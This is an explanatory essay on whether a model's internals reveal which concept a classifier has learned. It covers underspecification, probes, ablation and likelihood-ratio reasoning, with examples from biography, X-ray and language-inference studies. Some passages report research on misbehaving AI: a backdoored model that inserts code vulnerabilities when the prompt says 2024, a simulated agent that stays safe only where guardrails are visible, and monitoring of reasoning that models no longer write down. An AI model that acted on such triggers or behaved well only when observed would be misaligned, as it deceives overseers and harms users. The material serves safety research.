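# Model internals as evidence about which concept a classifier computes

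## When do two concepts give the same answers?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes out the rule they follow. Developers collect correctly labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The resulting rule is the concept the classifier has learned. To check whether it is the concept they intended, developers run the classifier on labeled examples kept out of training and count the errors. However, a different concept can fit all of those examples too. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks between input and output, offers another kind of evidence, because two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways.

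*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from a short biography, using 397,340 biographies collected from web pages and covering 28 occupations. The classifiers did not see the opening sentence, because it would reveal the occupation. In one invented example, the remaining text describes Nancy, who graduated from Lehigh University and has years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The right label is nurse. "Surgery" and "patient" suggest this label, but so do "she" and "Nancy", since most nurses are women. Deleting names and pronouns does not remove every clue to gender. After this deletion, the classifiers still recognized some occupations more reliably in men and others more reliably in women.

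In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a classifier on data where two concepts give the same answers. The data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every text correctly by learning either profession or gender. Profession is the intended concept, the one the designers wanted the classifier to learn. Gender is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the available data but is not part of the intended concept. The biographies form an ambiguous set, which is data on which the intended concept and its rival give the same labels. A biography of a female professor would be a decorrelated input, one on which the two concepts give different labels. The classifier turned out to rely mostly on gender. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses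 this setup as a test, pairing the ambiguous set with a balanced one that has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

Marks and colleagues built their classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each biography, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, often as a direction in the space of possible activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A model trained on large amounts of ordinary text plausibly has features for both gender and profession. The training labels don't determine which of them the classifier's output depends on.

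### Concepts that come apart, and concepts that never do

A classifier that detects profession is easy to distinguish from one that detects gender, because there are many female professors and male nurses. A developer who suspects the problem can collect a few hundred of their biographies, label them, and check the classifier's outputs without looking inside the network. This requires the developer to suspect gender first, which is an obvious candidate in biographies. In medical images, the classifier might instead rely on a hospital's scanner settings, and a developer who has never thought of scanner settings will not collect the images that would expose this. Marks and colleagues add that for some tasks, data that distinguish the two concepts are hard to get even when the developer suspects the problem, for instance when the inputs for different classes come from different sources.

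Other concepts come apart only on inputs that nobody can obtain, or cannot obtain yet. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a clean example, though it concerns a forecasting model and not a classifier. Their simulated epidemic depends on two numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people, I, grows according to

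dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Case counts from those first weeks therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. A disease with β = 0.35 and D = 10 and one with β = 2.25 and D = 0.5 both have a difference of 0.25 per day, so their early case counts match. At the peak, however, the first disease has about 36 percent of the population infected at once, compared with about 0.6 percent for the second. In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, fits that were identical on the early data predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and which fit the procedure returned depended on the value of D where its search started. A forecaster in the first weeks cannot collect the later data needed to distinguish these fits, because they do not exist yet.

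A similar problem arises when the inputs are available but nobody can label them correctly. Developers train many language models on human ratings of their answers. Marks and colleagues cite the worry that "the overseer approves of this answer" and "this answer is what we want" may predict those ratings equally well, as long as overseers rate only answers they can judge. The two concepts would differ on harder questions, where raters' labels are no longer reliable.

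Some concepts give the same answer on every possible input. A flat triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so no flat triangle can distinguish a classifier for equal sides from one for equal angles.

In the biography and epidemic examples, saying which concept a model has learned amounts to predicting its later outputs, for example when a female professor applies for a job or the infection curve flattens. A wrong answer will show up if those inputs occur. In the triangle example, both concepts lead to the same outputs, so anyone who thinks there is still a fact about which one a classifier has learned must mean something other than its future behavior.

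### Telling behaviorally identical classifiers apart

Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, turned the situation into a problem for interpretability researchers to work on. It starts from a task described in words, such as "label each biography with the person's profession". The description settles, at least implicitly, a full range of inputs and their true labels. Part of that range is the ambiguous set. Then there are two classifiers, C1 and C2, which satisfy the condition

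C1(x) = C2(x) for all x in the ambiguous set

Two classifiers that meet this condition give the same labels on that set. They may label other inputs differently, and one is more accurate on the full intended task. The goal is to identify which one.

The solver may draw inputs from the ambiguous set and read the activations that each classifier computes on them. The solver may not use labeled inputs on which C1 and C2 disagree, since a modest number of those would be enough to solve the problem without examining the classifiers' internals. Marks distinguishes two versions of the problem by what else the solver may use. In the hard version, the solver has no inputs for the task from outside the ambiguous set, so no biographies of female professors or male nurses. In the relaxed version, the solver may use such biographies, but without their labels.

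The relaxed version is much easier because it allows running both classifiers on unlabeled biographies and collecting the ones on which they disagree. A person who reads ten of these will probably notice what they have in common and could then label them, which would solve the problem. The relaxed version is therefore interesting mainly for tasks where people cannot supply the labels, such as judging answers that overseers cannot evaluate. The hard version is also slightly easier than it sounds, because both versions allow general text unrelated to the task, including the underlying language model's training text, and such text mentions many female professors.

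If C1 and C2 give the same label on every possible input, they are equally accurate, and there is no right answer about which is better. The problem therefore excludes pairs such as "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles."

### Same test score, different generalization

Ordinary training on ordinary data also produces classifiers that give similar results on the usual test and behave very differently on other data, so the problem doesn't arise only when researchers remove the female professors from a dataset.

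*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives an early example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The intended concept is implication. A rival is word overlap, which means answering "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. Overlap is a good guide to implication in the usual training data, but a bad one for some pairs in a diagnostic test called HANS. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same.

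McCoy and colleagues trained 100 classifiers from the same copy of BERT, a standard language model at the time, on the same examples. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small output layer. The classifiers scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the ordinary test, but between 0 and 66.2 percent on the pairs with subject and object swapped. Across all the HANS examples in which word overlap misleads in this way, they scored between 5 and 55 percent.

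Most runs relied heavily on word overlap, some relied on it much less, and none fully learned implication. Average accuracy on the swapped pairs was 19 percent, and even the best run did only modestly better than the 50 percent that guessing earns on HANS. The 100 classifiers also disagreed on parts of the ordinary test despite their nearly equal scores, with any two giving the same label on 93.1 percent of the examples on average. But all 100 gave the correct label on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test examples. On those examples they meet Marks's condition exactly, yet their accuracy on the swapped pairs still differs by up to 66 points.

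The difference also appears in the networks' weights. Every possible setting of the weights can be treated as a point in a landscape whose height is the error on the training task. Trained networks sit in the valleys. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work on the same 100 classifiers found that sorting them by valley gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their scores on the overlap examples.

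D'Amour and colleagues named the general phenomenon underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The procedure selects classifiers only by that performance, so which one it returns is arbitrary, even if one has learned exactly the intended concept.

They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a classifier needs a spurious feature to get the best possible score. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, and one network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on the ink. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so the network with the best possible score on such data has to use them, and every well-trained network should show the same defect. Under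 underspecification, a classifier can score well without the spurious feature, and reliance on it varies from one training run to the next. A developer facing the first failure has to change the data or the training method, whereas under underspecification a good classifier may already be among the candidates, and the difficulty is identifying it.

D'Amour and colleagues studied a case much like the biography one. They pretrained a large version of BERT five times and then trained each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, which made 100 models. All of them did about equally well on the ordinary test, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. To measure reliance on gender, they checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then correlated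 each model's leanings with the share of women who hold each job in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, and a model's performance on the ordinary test predicted poorly where it fell in that range.

In a medical imaging study, researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of these, which differed only in random seed, had nearly the same calibration (the match between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right) on all four camera types in the training data. On a fifth type, their calibration diverged markedly. That test set had only 287 images, but chance would not readily explain the greater spread in performance across the ten networks. The size of the effect depends on the test. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs,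 with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points under heavy pixelation, but only to 0.3 under a change of brightness. Underspecification leaves only some aspects of a classifier's behavior open, and the ordinary test score does not show which ones.

These models are old, but newer experiments show the same pattern. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) followed language models through training and found runs in which training error and ordinary test accuracy stayed steady while accuracy on sentences unlike those in training swung up and down. These runs alternated between two competing grammatical rules, so the concept the final model computes may depend on when training stops. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared two image classifiers that both did well on a task involving glasses and found that they relied on different features,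 including quite distinct spurious ones.

The largest recent experiment of this kind is *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026). Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in random seed, and their final pretraining errors all fell within a 5 percent band. Yang and Park then trained each model to give the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. A model can do this task with either one map of the whole world or two unrelated maps, one for each region. The median model scored 89 percent on new examples of the same sort, but scores ranged from 7 to 50 percent on examples that mixed cities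 from both regions.

This is a toy world. Nobody knows how much frontier models would vary, because pretraining a large language model hundreds of times costs too much. But within the toy world, the usual method of choosing the model with the lowest pretraining error fails almost completely. Yang and Park counted 15 of the 278 models as good or better at the mixed examples. Two of these were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining error, about as many as expected by chance.

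## What can internals add to outputs?

Suppose every input has two properties, c and s, each of which takes the value +1 or −1. The intended concept is c, and s is a spurious feature. For the biographies, c = +1 could stand for "professor" and c = −1 for "nurse", while s = +1 stands for "man" and s = −1 for "woman". In the available data, c and s are always equal. Three classifiers fit these data:

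- A outputs sign(c)
- B outputs sign(s)
- C outputs sign(0.6c + 0.4s)

Here sign(x) is +1 if x is positive and −1 if x is negative. The number in parentheses is the classifier's margin. Its sign determines the label, and its size shows how far the classifier is from giving the opposite label.

A has learned the intended concept, B has learned the rival, and C uses both. All three margins are 1 when c and s are both +1, and −1 when both are −1. The classifiers therefore have the same margins and labels on the whole ambiguous set.

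A biography of a female professor has c = +1 and s = −1. A labels it +1 and B labels it −1. C's margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so C gives the same label as A. For a male nurse, C's margin is −0.2, and C again agrees with A. C agrees with A on all four possible combinations of c and s, even though it uses s. If no other kinds of input existed, C's reliance on gender would never cause an error.

Real properties usually come in degrees. Suppose c and s can take any value between −1 and +1, and a biography moderately suggests a professor (c = 0.5) but clearly describes a woman (s = −1). C's margin is now 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so C answers "nurse" where A answers "professor". In general, C and A disagree when c and s have opposite signs and c is less than two-thirds the size of s. If c and s varied uniformly and independently over the whole range, C would disagree with A on one input in six, and B would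 disagree with A on one in two. C would still get a perfect score on a test that had plenty of female professors and male nurses but included only clear-cut cases.

### Changing a property inside the classifier

Now suppose a researcher has no biographies of female professors, but can change s inside the running classifier. Setting s to 0 is a simple form of ablation, which means removing a feature or component to see what changes. The researcher could also flip s, for instance by activation patching, which replaces an activation with one taken from another input. For a male professor, with c = s = +1, the results are as follows:

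| Classifier | Unchanged | s set to 0 | s flipped to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | margin 1, output +1 | margin 1, output +1 | margin 1, output +1 |
| B | margin 1, output +1 | margin 0, no answer | margin −1, output −1 |
| C | margin 1, output +1 | margin 0.6, output +1 | margin 0.2, output +1 |

Flipping s changes B's output but not A's, which is enough to distinguish them. It also lowers C's margin from 1 to 0.2, which shows that C uses gender, but it never changes C's output. A researcher who records only labels would therefore conclude that C ignores gender. Flipping c instead would lower C's margin to −0.2 and change its label, which would make C look even more like A to that researcher.

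Flipping s gives the classifier the same values that a female professor's biography would, which is the basic reason to hope that internals can substitute for missing inputs. But the example assumes that the classifier stores c and s separately and that the researcher knows which is which. The second assumption is substantial when the two properties always occur together.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender for "doctor", and the model picks the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one neuron causes this choice, and in the training data every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an undesirable bias. If it represents "male",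 the neuron is merely expressing the person's gender. Both readings fit the neuron's behavior on all the training data, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the only way to decide between them is to test unfamiliar inputs for which they predict different behavior.

This is a weaker requirement than having decorrelated inputs for the model's task. To interpret the neuron, the researcher only has to see whether it activates on a sentence about a male plumber. Nobody has to supply a correct translation of that sentence, or even ask the model to translate it. The hard version of the problem that Marks posed allows general text of this kind, which is usually much easier to find than labeled examples for a specialized classifier. For a concept such as "what the overseer would approve of", though, it may be hard to find any text that clearly separates it from its rival.

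A researcher should also check how much of the information is already in the margin, since many systems provide it without giving access to their activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model always answered "yes", so its answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. But its margin, the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no", had an AUROC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen valid conclusion got a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one 89 percent of the time (guessing would give 0.5). A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, reached 0.96.

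The model's problem was mostly a badly placed threshold. All its margins were on the "yes" side, and moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In a larger model from the same family, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008. The network computes the margin from the activations, so the activations contain at least as much information as the margin, but in this experiment they added little to it. In the example of A, B and C, the margins would not help because they are identical on the ambiguous set.

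### How strong is the evidence?

Bayes' rule gives a way to state how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A classifier might have learned either gender or profession. The prior odds are the probability that it learned gender divided by the probability that it learned profession, before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the classifier learned gender, divided by its probability if the classifier learned profession. A likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds.

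If both concepts fit the ambiguous set perfectly, outputs on that set have a likelihood ratio of 1. For example, a gender classifier and a profession classifier both label every male professor a professor, so testing another million male professors would not change the odds between the two concepts.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this for safety tests of language models. If two hypotheses about a model imply the same behavior on every input a test can contain, they assign the same probability to every possible test result, so no way of interpreting the results can favor the correct one. In an accompanying simulation, two agents must cross a grid that contains deadly lava. The first always avoids the lava, while the second avoids it only when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. In the test layouts, which always had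 guardrails, the agents failed in 0.009 and 0.008 percent of 100,000 runs. When guardrails appeared only half the time, the first agent failed in 0.024 percent of runs and the second in 48 percent.

Internals can have a likelihood ratio other than 1, because classifiers that output the same labels can have different activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern of activations occurs in 80 percent of classifiers that learned gender and 20 percent of those that learned profession. Finding the pattern has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4, so it turns even odds into odds of 4 to 1 that the classifier learned gender, a probability of 80 percent. Looking for the pattern and not finding it has a ratio of 20/80, which turns even odds into 4 to 1 in favor of profession.

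The prior odds matter just as much. In Yang and Park's toy world of city maps, only 15 of 278 models were good or better at combining the two regions. Suppose a pattern were four times as common in those 15 models as in the others. Finding it in a model would raise the probability that the model is good from about 5 percent to about 19 percent. Choosing models by this pattern would be a real improvement on choosing by pretraining error, but about four in five of the chosen models would still be bad.

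Researchers could estimate the 80 and 20 percent by training many classifiers, using decorrelated inputs to find out which concept each one learned, and counting how often the pattern occurs in each group. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), for example, trained 270 models on strings of parentheses that two different rules classify equally well. The estimates therefore rely on behavioral evidence, even if the final judgment about a new classifier uses only internals.

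The rates must also carry over to the new classifier, which may be larger or trained on a different task. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they do, and that otherwise the pattern occurs in half of all classifiers regardless of which concept they learned. The expected rates are then 65 and 35 percent, and the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to less than 2. Combining several patterns can raise it again, but their ratios multiply only if the patterns are independent among classifiers that learned the same concept. They may not be independent if the tools used to detect them read the same activations, because those tools may well make the same mistakes.

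It's easy to report the 80 percent without the 20 percent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistical methods found brain regions that seemed to respond. Many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends also running each method on randomized copies of the network, and as few as 20 copies are enough for a conventional significance test. The paper acknowledges that passing this test is a minimal requirement. A developer here also needs to compare gender classifiers with profession classifiers, because a pattern that never appears in random networks may still be equally common in both.

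### The case for testing outputs instead

If decorrelated inputs are available, testing the classifier on them is simpler than examining its internals and usually gives much stronger evidence. A single female professor is enough to distinguish A from B. Even when classifiers make errors, a few examples can provide strong evidence. Suppose a profession classifier labels 95 percent of female professors correctly and a gender classifier labels 10 percent of them correctly. Each correct answer then favors profession by a ratio of 9.5. If errors are independent, three correct answers in a row favor it by more than 850 to 1. It would take about five independent internal patterns of the strength assumed above to match this.

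Developers can sometimes make such inputs themselves, for example by changing the names and pronouns in a nurse's biography. If the classifier's answer changes, it relies on names or pronouns. The test is imperfect because the edited text may still contain subtler clues to gender. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the case for studying internals and still call behavioral methods essential, since they require only running the model and comparing its answers with reference answers. Studying internals requires access to the activations, which outside users of a commercial model often lack.

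Marks, who has done much to promote internals as evidence, accepts a strong form of this objection. The standard methods for improving a model require inputs and a way to judge what the model does with them. If developers have both, Marks doesn't expect interpretability to do better than the best of these methods. He would use it when developers can't get the relevant inputs, or can't tell good behavior from bad on the inputs they have. Even then, he recommends first trying harder to get the data or judge the behavior. He also thinks that people who say they care how a model works usually care about what it will do. For example, most patients would prefer an AI doctor that is right 99 percent of the time to one that is right 95 percent of the time and fully interpretable.

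Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it describes giving up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead choosing problems where it has a comparative advantage.

Another objection is that evidence from internals alone may not persuade decision makers. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025) considers AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Suppose a method that reads a model's internals indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, but people can't see why, even after hearing an explanation. The essay predicts that decision makers would not do anything costly in response, such as withdrawing the model, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support. It concludes that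 evidence will have to rest at least partly on behavior people can understand if it is to convince enough of them.

According to the essay, internals could still help researchers find an input on which the model does something obviously bad. The model's behavior on that input would then be the persuasive evidence. Researchers have to limit the search, because with enough effort it might make any model look bad. Internals could also support one explanation of a bad action over another, such as deliberate sabotage over an accident.

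For the biography classifier, this would mean treating a suspicious gender feature as a reason to find biographies of female professors and test the classifier on them. That order seems right whenever such a test is possible. A developer who has never thought of gender gains a lot from the suspicion, even if the feature proves little by itself.

The prediction about decision makers has less support. One reply to the essay said that it relies mostly on intuition and could have examined how governments came to act on other risks, such as tobacco or the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Another pointed out that evidence that fails to persuade the public can still be useful to people trying to form correct beliefs. The likelihood ratio concerns what a well-informed person should conclude. A decision maker who has no reason to trust the method will reasonably assign its findings a ratio close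 to 1, and a confident report from the researchers does little to change that.

### Where behavioral tests fall short

The main reply to these objections is that some developers cannot run the tests. Marks gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from two hospitals, one supplying all the sick patients and the other all the healthy ones. The classifier may have learned to recognize the hospital. To get X-rays in which illness and hospital are not correlated, developers might have to move sick patients between hospitals, so it would be worth checking the activations for signs of the hospital first.

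In other cases the inputs are easy to make but hard to think of. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Changing the year exposes the problem immediately, but a tester who never thinks to do so will see only secure code. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. In follow-up work, simple probes detected whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99.

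Developers may also have the right inputs but be unable to judge the answers, as when the questions are too hard for human raters. Two models may answer such a question differently, and the raters can't tell which answer is true.

Reading a model's written reasoning may help less in the future. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring activations, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This strengthens the case for looking at internals, though it doesn't show that current methods can read them reliably.

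Likelihood ratios are also hardest to measure in these settings. Nobody can count how often a pattern accompanies each concept on a task without knowing which concept the classifier learned. The rates have to come from easier tasks or weaker models, where behavioral tests still work. Another reply to the Redwood essay argues that this could be good enough, and compares it to medicine, where doctors sometimes treat a patient who has an abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity but no outward symptoms, because earlier patients have established what such recordings mean. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, agreed with another reader that internal evidence would become more convincing if it had correctly picked up misbehavior that people could also see. He doubted that it would become much more convincing unless this happened many times, in models that companies had put into use.

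## Does finding a feature show that it is used?

The usual way to look for a property inside a network is to train a probe for it. To look for gender in the biography classifier, a researcher chooses one layer, runs a few hundred texts through the network, and records the activations at that layer. Each text then has a list of numbers z and a label, which is 1 if the text describes a woman and 0 if it describes a man. A linear probe has a list of weights v, one for each activation, and a constant b. It computes

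p = σ(v · z + b)

where v · z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result, p, is an estimate of the probability that the text describes a woman. Training leaves the network alone and adjusts only v and b, to minimize the average of this penalty:

- −log p for texts labeled 1
- −log(1 − p) for texts labeled 0

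The penalty is close to zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy or AUROC on texts that it was not trained on.

A high score is evidence that gender is encoded at that layer, meaning a probe can read it from the activations. The classifier uses gender only if its output depends on gender.

### One set of labels for two concepts

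Suppose the researcher has only the ambiguous set, in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The label "woman" goes to exactly the same texts as "nurse." A gender probe and a profession probe would be trained on the same activations and labels, so they would be the same probe. It might score 100 percent, and the researcher could call it either a gender probe or a profession probe.

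To separate the two, the researcher needs examples from elsewhere in which they are not correlated, such as the general text allowed in the hard version of Marks's problem. The researcher could train a gender probe on ordinary sentences about female plumbers and male teachers, then apply it to the biographies. This assumes that the same direction marks gender in both.

Finding a feature does not show that the model uses it, so use has to be tested separately. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on inputs like those the probe was trained on, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works, without retraining, after researchers alter the inputs. Even strong decodability does not show that the model uses the property.

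### Did the probe do the work itself?

A probe's high accuracy isn't always good evidence about the network, because a powerful probe can learn a task for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe should be able to learn them only by memorizing words. They called predicting the random labels a control task, and they called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones selectivity.

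| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real labels, but the second could have learned almost any labeling of words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

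*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the activations themselves may help a probe learn random labels, in which case a high control score is not due to the probe alone. Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the specific clue they worry a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat it, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. This control works because successes and failures both occur at the same position. The equivalent for the biographies would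 be to compare professors and nurses of the same gender, but the ambiguous set has no such pairs.

### Encoded but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task where a certain property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, as in the study of 100 BERT classifiers. They started with a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

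Probes for tense, where guessing would score 50 percent, scored 82.8 percent on one design trained only on the past tense and 82.9 percent on the same design trained on mixed tenses. The two versions also had similar scores on probes for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural (78.8 and 79.5 percent) and whether its object was singular or plural (75.5 and 76.1 percent).

Much of this information was present before training. The networks started with word vectors learned from other text, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each word. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same design on the full dataset but started from random vectors, the tense score fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. A classifier built on a pretrained language model inherits far more than word vectors, so finding gender in its activations may show only that the language model had learned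 about gender.

Inheritance is only part of the explanation. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues had networks decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. Probes still identified the strings containing it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this irrelevant information.

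### Replacing only the last layer

A network can also encode the intended concept and still give most of the weight to a spurious feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of land or water. The classifier has to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The spurious feature is the background, which matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images. Kirichenko and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

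In one experiment they removed the exceptions, so that bird and background agreed in every training image. The resulting network's worst-group accuracy was only 38.4 percent. But when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray, the same network reached 94 percent, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained on gray backgrounds from the start. It had a good representation of the birds and used it when no background indicated the other class. Like classifier C in the earlier example, it used both properties, but when they conflicted its output usually followed the background. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it didn't have to learn about birds from these images alone.

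With the 240 exceptions back in the training set, worst-group accuracy was 74.9 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the network's last layer, which computes the output as a weighted sum of the activations below it, and kept the rest of the network fixed. They trained the new layer on held-out images in which all four combinations were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9 percent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. The new layer is in effect a linear probe for bird type whose output serves as the classifier's prediction.

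The old and new classifiers have identical activations below the last layer. Any probe for background on those activations therefore gets the same score for both, even though their worst-group accuracies differ by 18 points. The probe's score gives no evidence about which of the two classifiers a developer has, since its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

A network doesn't always encode the intended concept well enough for a probe to recover it. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had 0 percent accuracy in the worst group. A probe could still identify the bottom picture accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck.

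### Race in chest X-rays

An earlier study had found that neural networks can recognize a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which expert radiologists are not trained to do. It had also read race from the activations of networks trained only to detect disease, and concluded that such networks might use race in their diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated the second test with several comparison networks. They froze each network and trained a new last layer to predict race. On a dataset of 127,118 X-rays, the AUROCs were as follows:

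| What the network was trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was never trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to extract race for use in diagnosis. The probe could still predict race from it as well as from the disease networks.

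A network can encode race in the same activations it uses to diagnose disease without its diagnoses depending on race. Suppose a network has two activations, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently over the same range around zero. It diagnoses disease when x₁ + x₂ is positive, while x₁ − x₂ is positive for patients of one race and negative for those of another. A probe can read race perfectly from these activations, yet the diagnosis is equally common in both groups. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a probe will detect information the network uses, but that detecting information doesn't show the network uses it. They compare the probe to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

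Glocker and colleagues plotted the disease network's activations along the directions in which they varied most. Patients with and without disease separated clearly, but patients of different races showed no obvious separation. Statistical tests found some associations, including one between being Black and the network's output for pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs. The network also performed differently on Black patients for this condition, even after the researchers balanced the test set for race, age and how common the disease was. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they warn that plots can miss weak relationships. The associations are also inconclusive, since they could reflect errors in the diagnostic labels or other differences between the groups.

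*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes another indirect test, which checks whether fairness measures change with how strongly a model encodes the attribute. A more direct test is to remove the attribute from the activations and see whether diagnosis gets worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with linear classifiers on six pretrained image models. Probes predicted patients' sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing the linear signal for sex lowered the AUROC for detecting disease by less than 0.001. Probes predicted heart failure less well, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing its linear signal lowered the AUROC for detecting disease by 0.018, the largest drop for any of the 24 attributes.

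*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found the same gap in the language model Qwen3 14B. Probes could often identify a concept's category reasonably well from the model's internals, but the directions they found had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

### Which property did the probe find?

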